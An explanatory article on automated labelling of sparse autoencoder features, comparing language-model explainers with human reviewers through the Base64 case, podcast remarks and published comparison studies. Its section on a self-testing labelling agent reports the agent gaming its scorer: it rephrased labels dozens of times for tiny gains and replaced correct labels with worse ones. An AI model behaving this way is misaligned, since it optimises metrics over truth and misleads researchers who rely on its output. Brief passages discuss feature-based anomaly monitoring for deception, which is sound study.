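# Can language models label specialist features in neural networks better than human reviewers?

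## What features are and how a language model labels them

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A common approach is to break the network's internal activity into features and label each one. A feature is a direction in that activity that researchers take to stand for one concept or pattern, and its label is a short description of what it responds to. Feature sets now run to millions, too many for people to read through, so a language model, called the explainer, usually writes the labels. Some features are specialist, meaning that they concern things few reviewers know, such as a chemical element, an encoding or a script they cannot read. Whether an explainer labels these features better than people do depends on which people it is compared with and how the labels are tested.

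### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. A neuron is one unit in a layer and produces one number in the list. The subject model is the network whose activations researchers are trying to interpret.

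Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of those it overlaps with. This works because most features are absent from most text. Korean and HTTP requests, for example, seldom appear together, so confusion between them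 does little harm.

Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to one another would also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions did not line up with individual neurons. Under either explanation, individual neurons are the wrong unit to label.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the subject model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, often called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

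x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the vector of activations for one token, and b is a baseline vector that is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one with as many entries as x. The activation of feature i on this token is fᵢ(x), which is zero if the feature is inactive and larger the more strongly the feature is present. Σᵢ denotes the sum of the contributions of all the features in the dictionary.

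The autoencoder has two layers. The first computes the numbers fᵢ(x) from x and sets any negative result to zero. The second multiplies each number by its feature's direction and adds the results to reconstruct x. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the size of the fᵢ(x). The penalty makes the description sparse by driving most of the fᵢ(x) to zero on any given token.

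Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. One of their features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation is high. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features left up to 35% uncaptured.

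### From activating examples to a label

The autoencoder supplies a direction and a list of numbers, but no description in words. Automated labelling began with neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to autoencoder features, and its version is a fair guide to how automated labelling works.

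They first run the subject model over a sample of 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and list the activation strengths after each example. They then prompt an explainer model, here Llama 3.1 70B, to describe briefly what the marked text has in common. The prompt includes sample cases with answers. In one, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the answer given is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with positive sentiment. A million labels produced this way cost about $200.

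The quality of a label depends on which examples the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest activations of a feature connected with the word "buffer", it produced a label about things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths also showed weaker uses, including "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the label's detection score (explained below) rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The same change made the label worse for a feature about food. The wider sample obscured the pattern, the explainer gave a vague label about prepositions and articles, and the score dropped from 0.89 to 0.54.

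The method has changed little since. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from October 2026, still marks active tokens with angle brackets and asks a language model, now Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a label of at most 20 words. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets users search more than 50 million of them, including by the meaning of their labels. Its pages also show that the evidence for a feature can support different labels. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini's label is about sentences that explain the purpose of a document, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is about instructional text that guides readers through information. These labels overlap but would not fit exactly the same passages.

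### Testing the label

A label is a guess, so researchers test it by having a language model, the scorer, use the label alone to predict where the feature will be active in text that the explainer has not seen. Three versions of this test are widely used.

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for chance. Bricken and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, over 540 token predictions per feature. Simulation is slow and expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much.

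For the detection score, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. For the fuzzing score, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. A label can score well on one and poorly on the other. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, had a fuzzing score of 0.9 but a detection score of 0.43. The scorer could recognise the right kind of verb once it was marked, but the label was too vague about context to pick out the passages where the feature was active.

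Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so the share of correct answers is a fair measure. Unequal numbers require balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. An example from EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, shows why. A feature is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test contains 10 active passages, six with "don't" and four with "won't", and 40 inactive ones. Twelve of the inactive passages are near misses, which resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive. They contain "stop" in some other setting, such as "bus stop". A scorer that applied each label faithfully would produce the following results.

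| Label | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 10 of 10 | 28 of 40 | 76% | 85% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 92% | 80% |
| no label; scorer always answers "no" | 0 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 80% | 50% |

Plain accuracy ranks the empty strategy in the last row above a label that is half right. Balanced accuracy gives that strategy 50%, the same as a coin toss. The score for the broad label, "the word 'stop'", depends heavily on the 12 near misses. Random text would contain hardly any, so the broad label would score almost as well as the correct one. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of corpus, examples, explainer and wording together affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

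### Why larger dictionaries yield more technical features

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that choice affects what there is to label. As the dictionary grows, one broad feature tends to be replaced by several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In their 512-feature dictionary, a single feature responds mainly to the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their 16,384-feature dictionary has separate features for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and topology, and in writing on gravitation and field theory. These features also affect the subject model's predictions differently. The algebra feature makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely as the next word, while the physics feature makes "gauge" and "Lagrangian" more likely. A reviewer of the examples sees the same highlighted "the" each time and has to work out the field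 from the surrounding words. Features for everyday concepts split too. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

The sparsity penalty explains much of this splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would cover them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can hold one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one feature, which the penalty favours. Splitting is therefore weak evidence about how the subject model organises its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) goes further and argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid breaking up hierarchies of concepts, whatever the network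 does.

Larger dictionaries also pick up concepts that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues checked this by adding features from a large autoencoder to a small one. Some features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what was already there, while others improved it by adding new information. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), about a third of the features are new in this sense when a dictionary doubles in size. The new features tend to represent rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had their own feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. They estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of around a billion working features.

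Both processes should make specialist features more common as dictionaries grow, although this inference rests on examples, not a count. Labels do not automatically become more specific as features do. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) cites a published set of annotations in which 101 different features share the label "plural nouns".

### Noticing, naming and the choice of reviewer

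Writing a label involves noticing what the activating examples have in common and knowing what that thing is called. For most features the second part is trivial. For specialist features it may be the whole difficulty. One feature in the study by Bricken and colleagues responds to the letters "pone" in citations. Nobody could miss the pattern, but only a reader familiar with scientific references will know that it abbreviates the journal PLOS ONE. In other cases the name is easy and the pattern is hard. The Arabic-script feature stays inactive on certain tokens in the middle of Arabic text, where a different feature takes over. Those tokens turn out to be the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Any reader of Arabic knows the word for that, but first has to notice that the gaps fall there. (One of the Base64 features, which the next section takes up, is hard on both counts.)

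Explainers can also fail to notice a pattern or to name it. When Neuronpedia's staff ran existing explainers on a model trained only on Python code, they got labels such as "snippets of code", and had to write a specialised explainer to get anything more specific. The existing explainers presumably knew Python well enough but missed how one feature's examples differed from other code. OpenAI has also suggested that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. A reviewer might notice the pattern in such a neuron's examples, but neither people nor models would be able to name it.

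The distinction matters for any comparison with people, because people differ much more in the names they know than explainers' training data would suggest. A general reviewer labels features without training in the feature's field. General reviewers wrote the human labels in OpenAI's 2023 study, for which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit contractors and members of their own team. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the paper's authors judged how interpretable the features were. A domain expert is trained in the feature's field, such as a biochemist for a protein feature or a native reader for a feature of a foreign script.

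If an explainer labels a chemistry feature better than a general reviewer, the reason may simply be that its training covered more chemistry, and a chemist might have written the same label at a glance. The explainer would still be useful, because the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about 12 million working features, and no laboratory can find the right specialist for each of them. To label the feature better than the chemist, an explainer would have to identify something in the examples that the chemist had overlooked, which is a much stronger claim. That claim is also harder to test, since the test requires the right expert for each feature and, ideally, an independent record of what the feature should be called, such as a protein database or a decoding program.

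## The Base64 feature and other single cases

The best-documented specialist feature comes from the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied at Anthropic in 2023. It responds to certain strings of Base64, a way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters so that systems designed for text can carry it. Base64 appears in web addresses, email attachments and the source code of web pages, and to most readers it looks like random letters and digits. People worked out what the feature responds to, but only with a decoder. In 2024 the case prompted an argument about whether people will be able to label the features of stronger models.

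### One Base64 feature becomes three

In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature, A/0/45, appears to be active on every token of a Base64 string. (The code gives the subject model, dictionary and feature, in that order.) In the dictionary of 4,096 features, three features together cover the same tokens. All three make typical Base64 fragments such as "zf" and "Gp" more likely as the next token. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. A/1/1544 is active on some Base64 strings and inactive on others that look much the same, with no obvious rule.

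Bricken and colleagues attribute the division between letters and digits to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the subject model receives it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut the string Bq89mp into Bq, 89 and mp. If the current token is a single digit, the next one therefore cannot begin with a digit, even in an otherwise random string. The digit feature's effect on the subject model's predictions fits this explanation, since the feature favours largely the same next tokens as the letter feature but gives much less weight to digits. An expert on Base64 could label this feature "digits in Base64" without knowing why the subject model would need it.

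The clue to A/1/1544 was the token ICAgICAg, to which the feature responded particularly strongly. This token is the Base64 form of six spaces, as a short calculation shows. ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space, gives the space the number 32, which a computer stores as one byte of eight binary digits, 00100000. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 binary digits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. The 64 possible values are written as A to Z (0 to 25), a to z (26 to 51), the digits 0 to 9 (52 to 61), + (62) and / (63).

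| Step | Result for three spaces |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 00100000 00100000 00100000 |
| The same digits in sixes | 001000 000010 000000 100000 |
| As ordinary numbers | 8, 2, 0, 32 |
| As Base64 characters | I, C, A, g |

Six spaces are encoded in Base64 as ICAgICAg. Indented code often contains long runs of spaces, so the token ICAg was a sign that the strings might contain readable text.

Bricken and colleagues checked this by decoding the strongest activating examples of all three features. The examples were fragments, and Base64 decodes correctly only from the start of a group of four characters. For example, starting one character late in ICAgICAg gives CAgI, which decodes to three backspace codes instead of three spaces. The researchers therefore picked the stretch of each example that produced the most printable characters. The examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded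 to ASCII text, while none of the top examples for the other two features did.

The text is unlikely to be an accident, although picking the best stretch makes accidental text easier to find. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so nine random bytes (twelve characters of Base64) would all be printable about once in 7,500 tries. The same search also found no text in the examples for the other two features, which serve as a control.

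The subject model had only one layer, and it could have told these strings apart without decoding them. When Base64 encodes printable ASCII text, the first character of every group of four is always a capital letter from I to Z or a lowercase letter from a to f. When it encodes random data, any of the 64 characters can appear there. The model could have learned regularities like this one, or just common fragments such as ICAg. "Base64 that encodes ASCII text" therefore describes well when the feature is active, but it does not explain how the subject model recognises the strings.

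Reviewers with less knowledge would have written different labels. The first two columns of labels below illustrate what they might have written, and the last gives the findings of Bricken and colleagues.

| Feature | Reader who has never met Base64 | Reader who recognises Base64 | Reader with a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | letters in random strings | letters in Base64 | letters in Base64 |
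| A/1/2364 | digits in random strings | digits in Base64 | digits in Base64 |
| A/1/1544 | random strings | Base64 strings | Base64 that encodes ASCII text |

The label "Base64 strings" would fit every activating example of A/1/1544, but it also fits the Base64 strings on which the feature is inactive. A reviewer who looks only at activating examples would never find that out.

### Does interpretability need people with esoteric knowledge?

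Trenton Bricken, the paper's first author, described the case in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. He recalled that the third feature had puzzled the team until a colleague with unusually detailed knowledge of Base64 recognised it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, wondered whether smarter models would therefore be harder to interpret, since each discovery would depend on somebody with the right esoteric knowledge. He imagined a model proposing a million-line change to a program and asked whether any person could tell apart two features at work in it.

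The Base64 case supports only part of this inference. The subject model was tiny, and the rule for decoding Base64 fits in a paragraph. The feature was hard to label because few people know that rule well enough to spot encoded spaces. So reviewers can fail to label a feature because they lack the relevant knowledge, even when the subject model is very weak. But language models pick up obscure written facts in training, so the same case is also a reason to have an explainer do the labelling. Patel's worry applies more strongly to concepts that neither people nor explainers have.

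Bricken began his reply with anomaly detection. Researchers do not tell a sparse autoencoder which concepts to look for, so it can produce features that nobody expected, as it did here. Bricken argued that a strange feature becoming active for the first time is a red flag, even before anyone knows what the feature means. Earlier in the interview, he sketched a more elaborate, hypothetical version of this method. Researchers could compare a model's features before and after further training, find the region that other features had moved away from to make room for a new behaviour, and then search for inputs that activate it.

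This kind of alarm has the advantage of working without labels, but somebody still has to decide what each alarm means. Rare features would set it off often. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 168 features were inactive throughout a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. If any of these became active during monitoring, the cause might only be a rare kind of text. The alarm would also miss features that are routinely active. A/1/1544 responds to material found in ordinary training text, so its activity would look normal. A familiar feature may also have odd activations that its label leaves out, a possibility that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises about automatically written labels.

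Patel raised the problem again when Bricken returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025. Patel objected that a researcher might find a feature and still not know whether it explained deception or something else. Bricken described anomaly detection, which looks for troubling or unusual internal activity, as one tool among several, alongside questioning the model and training simple detectors for particular behaviours.

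### When a coarse label is enough

Bricken also suggested using coarser features, so that a single Base64 feature replaces the three. Someone who only wants to know whether a model is reading or writing encoded material can then watch A/0/45 and ignore how it splits. But merging the features would erase the distinction needed to tell whether the encoded material is text, which could carry hidden instructions.

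Bricken gave the example of researchers who want to know whether a model represents anthrax. A dictionary of 2,000 features might contain only a general biology feature, and an anthrax feature might appear only in a dictionary of a million. He proposed starting with the small dictionary and looking for finer features only near the biology feature, and only when something in that direction became active. This would avoid most of the work of building and labelling the large dictionary.

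The plan depends on the anthrax feature pointing in roughly the same direction as the biology feature. Sholto Douglas, the other guest, asked what would happen if the anthrax feature turned up somewhere unrelated, such as among features for coffee cans. Bricken said this would surprise him, but researchers would have to check. In their paper, Bricken and colleagues found that similar features tend to have similar directions, which favours the plan. They also found that features both split and merge as dictionaries grow, so the arrangement is more complicated than a tree in which every narrow feature has one broad parent. A search down only one branch could therefore miss some relevant features.

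Sometimes, though, the coarse label is the better one. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking labels, which three interpretability researchers were given to use. One of them compared two features of the model Gemma 2 9B. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". Together, they seemed to cover the words beginning with "sta", with "state" split off for no apparent reason. The explainers' labels were accurate for each feature separately, and the researcher noticed the problem only by reading the two sets of examples side by side. Comparing neighbouring features revealed a real distinction in the Base64 case but an arbitrary one here, and a reviewer who looked for a subtle specialist meaning in it would have been wasting time.

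### The Latin plant names

Bricken told Patel that a model "can already beat the human in some cases" at labeling features. He said he knew of cases in which a person labels a feature as responding to Latin words and a model then narrows the label to Latin words that define plants.

The story is plausible, because text about plants is full of Latin names and a reviewer in a hurry could easily stop at "Latin". But the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript has only the anecdote. Bricken did not identify the feature, the subject model, the explainer or the person involved, and he gave no activating examples or scores. The person may have known no botany and been unable to name the pattern, or may have been a gardener who failed to notice it. Either would be a general reviewer, so the story is not evidence about whether an explainer can beat a botanist.

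It is also unclear whether the model's label was right. A narrower label is better only if the feature is inactive on the cases it excludes. A fair test would include plant names such as *Quercus robur* and other Latin terms, such as the animal name *Canis lupus*, the muscle name *biceps brachii* and the legal term *habeas corpus*. If the feature was active on all of them, the person's label was correct and the model's was too narrow. A model could easily make that mistake if the examples in its prompt happened to come from texts about plants.

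Bricken was speaking from memory and got a detail about the Base64 features slightly wrong. He told Patel that the digit feature predicted more digits, but in his paper the feature gives digits much less weight. The error is small, but the Latin story depends entirely on an equally small detail, the difference between "Latin words" and "Latin words that define plants".

Patel then suggested that labelling at scale would need many models working out what another model's features mean. Bricken agreed and added that a model could edit the input text, predict whether the feature would be active, and check. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which agents propose a label, design test sentences, analyse the results and revise the label. In the comparison with Neuronpedia's method, both methods used GPT-5 and started from the same activating examples. For features from layer 3 of the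 subject models, SAGE's labels scored higher in all six reported comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same model behind both methods, the improvement came from the procedure and not from greater knowledge.

Active testing would have settled the Base64 question quickly. An agent could encode an English sentence and the same number of random bytes, then see which string activated A/1/1544. But a person or model would first have to suspect that the content of the strings mattered, perhaps after recognising ICAgICAg.

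### Later corrections in both directions

In the closest published parallel to the Latin story, one model corrects another. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents an explainer trained for labelling and compares two of its labels with Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions. The trained explainer narrowed this to the programming language Dart and named items from Dart code, such as package:flutter. The second label changed from "third-person singular verbs" to the word "Hates" in film titles.

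Unlike the Latin example, these corrections were tested. The researchers generated new texts from each label and measured how strongly the texts activated the feature. Texts written from the two Neuronpedia labels did not activate the features, while two texts written from the "Hates" label activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence that the feature responds to something the new label describes. But the feature may also respond to other things, and the two cases were chosen to illustrate the method's strengths.

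Kim and colleagues recorded people disagreeing with labels written by models. Their three participants judged feature labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three models labeled one feature "missing". A participant with three years of experience in interpretability and alignment looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the label. Looking more closely later, the same participant noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label, correcting the earlier mistake.

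Understanding "citation omitted" requires no specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues attribute the mistake to anchoring, because this participant read the proposed label before the examples and then looked for matches to it. The participant reversed two other rejections in the same way. The other two participants studied the examples first and did not show this pattern. When one of them could not find a concept in a feature's examples, they tried the explainers' suggestion, "careful examination of records", but found several examples that did not fit and marked the label as needing revision.

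Researchers also correct labels during ordinary work. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label groups of words in context that a sparse autoencoder had picked out. Claude wrote a label, then checked it against the examples in a second round. The researchers still found inaccurate labels, which they rewrote by hand where they could, and they discarded groups that no label fitted.

### From single cases to rates

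Bricken and colleagues describe their close studies of individual features as an existence proof, and acknowledge that they cherry-picked the features. The cases above have the same limits. The Base64 case proves that a feature can have a precise meaning that most reviewers would miss. The Dart and "citation omitted" cases show that an explainer's label can hold up when challenged or improve on an earlier one. None of these cases shows how common such results are, because people seldom write about features that didn't surprise them.

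A random sample gives a better idea of how often existing labels are wrong. Before training a new explainer, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inspected 200 random features of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and their Neuronpedia labels. It found a coherent pattern in only 45 features, of which 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. With so few features, the true error rate for coherent ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Even the lower figure would mean that people can often improve on an explainer's label when they can see the pattern themselves.

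The other 155 features matter more for specialist labelling. The researchers set them aside because the strongest activating examples seemed too varied to share a pattern. Many probably do lack one, but others may have a pattern that only a specialist would recognise. The examples for A/1/1544 at least looked alike to people who could not decode them. If a specialist feature's examples don't look alike, a general reviewer will see only a mixture. When people decide which features make sense before anyone checks the labels, they can remove the features on which an explainer with wider knowledge might have done better than they did.

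The study by Kim and colleagues has a similar limitation. A classifier extended the three participants' judgements to all 16,384 features, and between 43% and 47% of the features fell into a category for those with no coherent pattern. The participants were experts in interpretability, not in the fields that the features might concern, so they could not tell a meaningless feature from one whose meaning they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

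## Humans and language models labelling the same features

The most direct way to compare people with language models is to have both label the same features, then score the labels in the same way. Researchers have done this several times since 2023. People scored higher than the models in OpenAI's early study, about the same in three comparisons from 2024, and much lower in the most recent one. However, the people were mostly contractors or machine-learning researchers, and nearly all the features the studies describe concern ordinary language or everyday objects.

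### Contractors against GPT-4

In OpenAI's 2023 study, contractors labelled some of the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 also labelled. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than the human ones, though its summary gives no average score for the human labels. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the study's data, puts the average for GPT-4's labels at 0.15 in simulation scoring and describes the human scores as low too. Only about 1,000 of GPT-4's 307,200 labels scored 0.8 or more.

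GPT-4 did worse than the humans, but neither did well. One likely reason for the poor results is that both were labelling single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The neurons that OpenAI singles out in its credits include some that respond to similes, one that responds to breaks in a pattern and one for "don't stop". Finding these takes careful observation but no specialist knowledge.

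In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe another method from 2023, SASC (Summarize and Score), which used GPT-3 to label features of BERT, an older language model from Google. This time, the language model's labels scored higher than the human ones. But the test may have favoured GPT-3, which also wrote new text from each label so that the researchers could measure how strongly the text activated the feature. GPT-3 may have worked better from its own phrasing than from a human's.

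### Roughly level in 2024

In EleutherAI's first comparison, from July 2024, language models labelled 350 features of GPT-2 and one researcher, Gonçalo Paulo, labelled 35. With a tenth as many features, the margin of error on his average score would be about three times as wide as the models', other things being equal. EleutherAI concluded that the models' labels were similar to the human ones. It also warned that people do not always write labels to maximise detection and fuzzing scores, so labels that people find good may need a different test.

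Paulo and colleagues later obtained human labels for 100 features. The table shows the median scores. The embedding score measures how well a small model can find the activating passages by comparing their meaning with the label's.

| Who wrote the labels | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
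| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

On fuzzing and detection, the human labels score about the same as those from the two larger models. A difference of 0.01 means little when detection scores for the middle half of the human labels range from 0.64 to 0.85. The human labels score clearly higher on simulation. Simulation works token by token, so the human labels may have contained more detail about which tokens matter and how much.

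Neither EleutherAI comparison had an independent record of what each feature should be called. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) created such a record by building 85 artificial neurons for images and choosing what each one responded to. For example, one neuron responded to stripes, another to either trains or instruments, and another to a dog with a leash. MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V, labelled the neurons. It can generate and edit images and measure how a neuron responds. Human experts labelled a quarter of the neurons with the same tools, writing their own programs to run experiments.

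Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the correct label beside two others and picked the closer match. They preferred MAIA's label to the expert's in 53% of trials. Against labels from an older system, MILAN, they preferred the experts' labels 83% of the time and MAIA's 73%. These two figures slightly favour the experts, although they may not cover the same neurons. On real neurons from three vision models, MAIA's labels were often about as good as the experts' at predicting which images would activate a neuron. None of this tested specialist knowledge. The artificial neurons had to respond to simple things because the software behind them could not reliably detect anything else.

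### A trained explainer beats a researcher

The clearest result in favour of an explainer in 2024 came from the research organisation Transluce. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had four people label some neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, then gave 100 random neurons to the one whose labels consistently scored highest, who was also a co-author of the paper. This annotator saw the same activating examples as the explainer and could test labels on the scorer before choosing one. The annotator spent six hours on the task, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron. In simulation scoring, the explainer's labels averaged 0.61 and the annotator's 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

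EleutherAI's warning does not apply here, because the annotator was trying to score well, but the explainer had other advantages. Choi and colleagues had trained the scorer on labels from a similar explainer. With a scorer that lacked this training, the gap shrank, with the explainer scoring 0.38 and the annotator 0.34, and the explainer did better on 65 neurons. The explainer also had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the annotator made three on average. Extra attempts can greatly improve the best score. For one neuron, five machine-written labels scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and only the highest-scoring label identified the pattern, word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB".

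Training and repeated attempts may also explain why Paulo and colleagues found the opposite, with human labels ahead by 0.06 in simulation scoring. Their explainers had no special training for the task. Choi and colleagues trained their explainer on labels that had scored well in simulation, then used simulation again to choose among its attempts. The two studies also used different subject models and scorers, and one labelled autoencoder features while the other labelled neurons, so this is only a plausible explanation.

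One of the neurons Choi and colleagues show does belong to a technical field. It responds to text about reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. The annotator's label named the field, listed words such as "policy" and "converge", and scored 0.74. The explainer's label also named the field, gave "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate" as examples, and scored 0.83.

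The annotator was a machine-learning researcher, and so close to a domain expert for this neuron. Both labels identified the field, so the explainer's higher score came from the details. A specialist would probably correct one of those details, "confidence rate", because it is not a standard term in reinforcement learning. The explainer seems to have combined "upper confidence bound" and "learning rate", which both appear in the activating examples.

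### An audit of 50 automated labels

The most lopsided result comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the Fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentored research programme. They studied a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their standard pipeline was Delphi, which Paulo and colleagues released. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the automated labels and also did the scoring.

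Before the comparison, the researchers checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features by hand. Each label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and have clear boundaries. It also had to mention any clear effect the feature had on the subject model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed at least one of these requirements.

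| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | The label listed many tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | The label described the text before words about applications, but not the prediction of those words |
| Factually wrong | 2 | The label was about "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u" |
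| Unclear or too long | 3 | The label spent 89 words on days and times where 14 words were enough |

Only two labels were false, so the 38% is not an error rate in the usual sense. The other false label described a feature as responding to the word "on" when it responds to nouns connected with television. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the requirements and judged the labels themselves, and their post mentions no outside judge who was unaware of where the labels came from.

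The "u" error is a clear case of a person noticing something that an explainer missed. A language model processes each token as a single unit and has no direct access to its letters, whereas a person looking at a column of marked tokens can quickly spot a shared last letter. Spotting the letter takes no specialist knowledge, but some specialist features might also depend on spelling, and even an explainer with expert knowledge of the field could miss those for the same reason.

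### An agent that tests its own labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix the failures. Like SAGE, it proposes a label and tests it on sentences it writes, including edge cases meant to disprove the label and pairs that differ only in the suspected trigger. For one feature, it tried sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" was not enough to activate the feature, which was about recorded evidence. The agent can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the subject model writes (called steering) to see how the feature affects the output.

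In selected cases the agent corrected Delphi's mistakes, including the one about television. But it also tried to raise scores without learning anything new. For one feature, after five rounds of testing, it rephrased the label 45 times seeking a 2% improvement. In several runs it found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. It seldom used steering, because learning a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the detection or fuzzing score. Labelling each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70.

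Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked experienced interpretability researchers to write labels, to find out whether the scores had a ceiling. The researchers had more extensive tools than most human labellers in earlier studies. They could browse examples on Neuronpedia, test their own sentences and steer the subject model. The final comparison covers 27 features.

| Who wrote the labels | Features won | Average | Embedding | Fuzzing | Detection |
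|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 13 | 83.8% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Agent | 13 | 81.6% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| Interpretability researchers | 1 | 67.6% | 85.9% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

The summary at the top of the post gives 58% for people, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the first figure is a detection score and the other two are averages of all three scores. People still score 14 to 16 points lower on the average and more than 20 points lower on detection.

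### Were the human labels really worse?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were better than their scores suggest. The strongest activating examples of a feature often show a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much less tidy. The researchers also looked at these and added qualifications to their labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne say this made the labels more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply.

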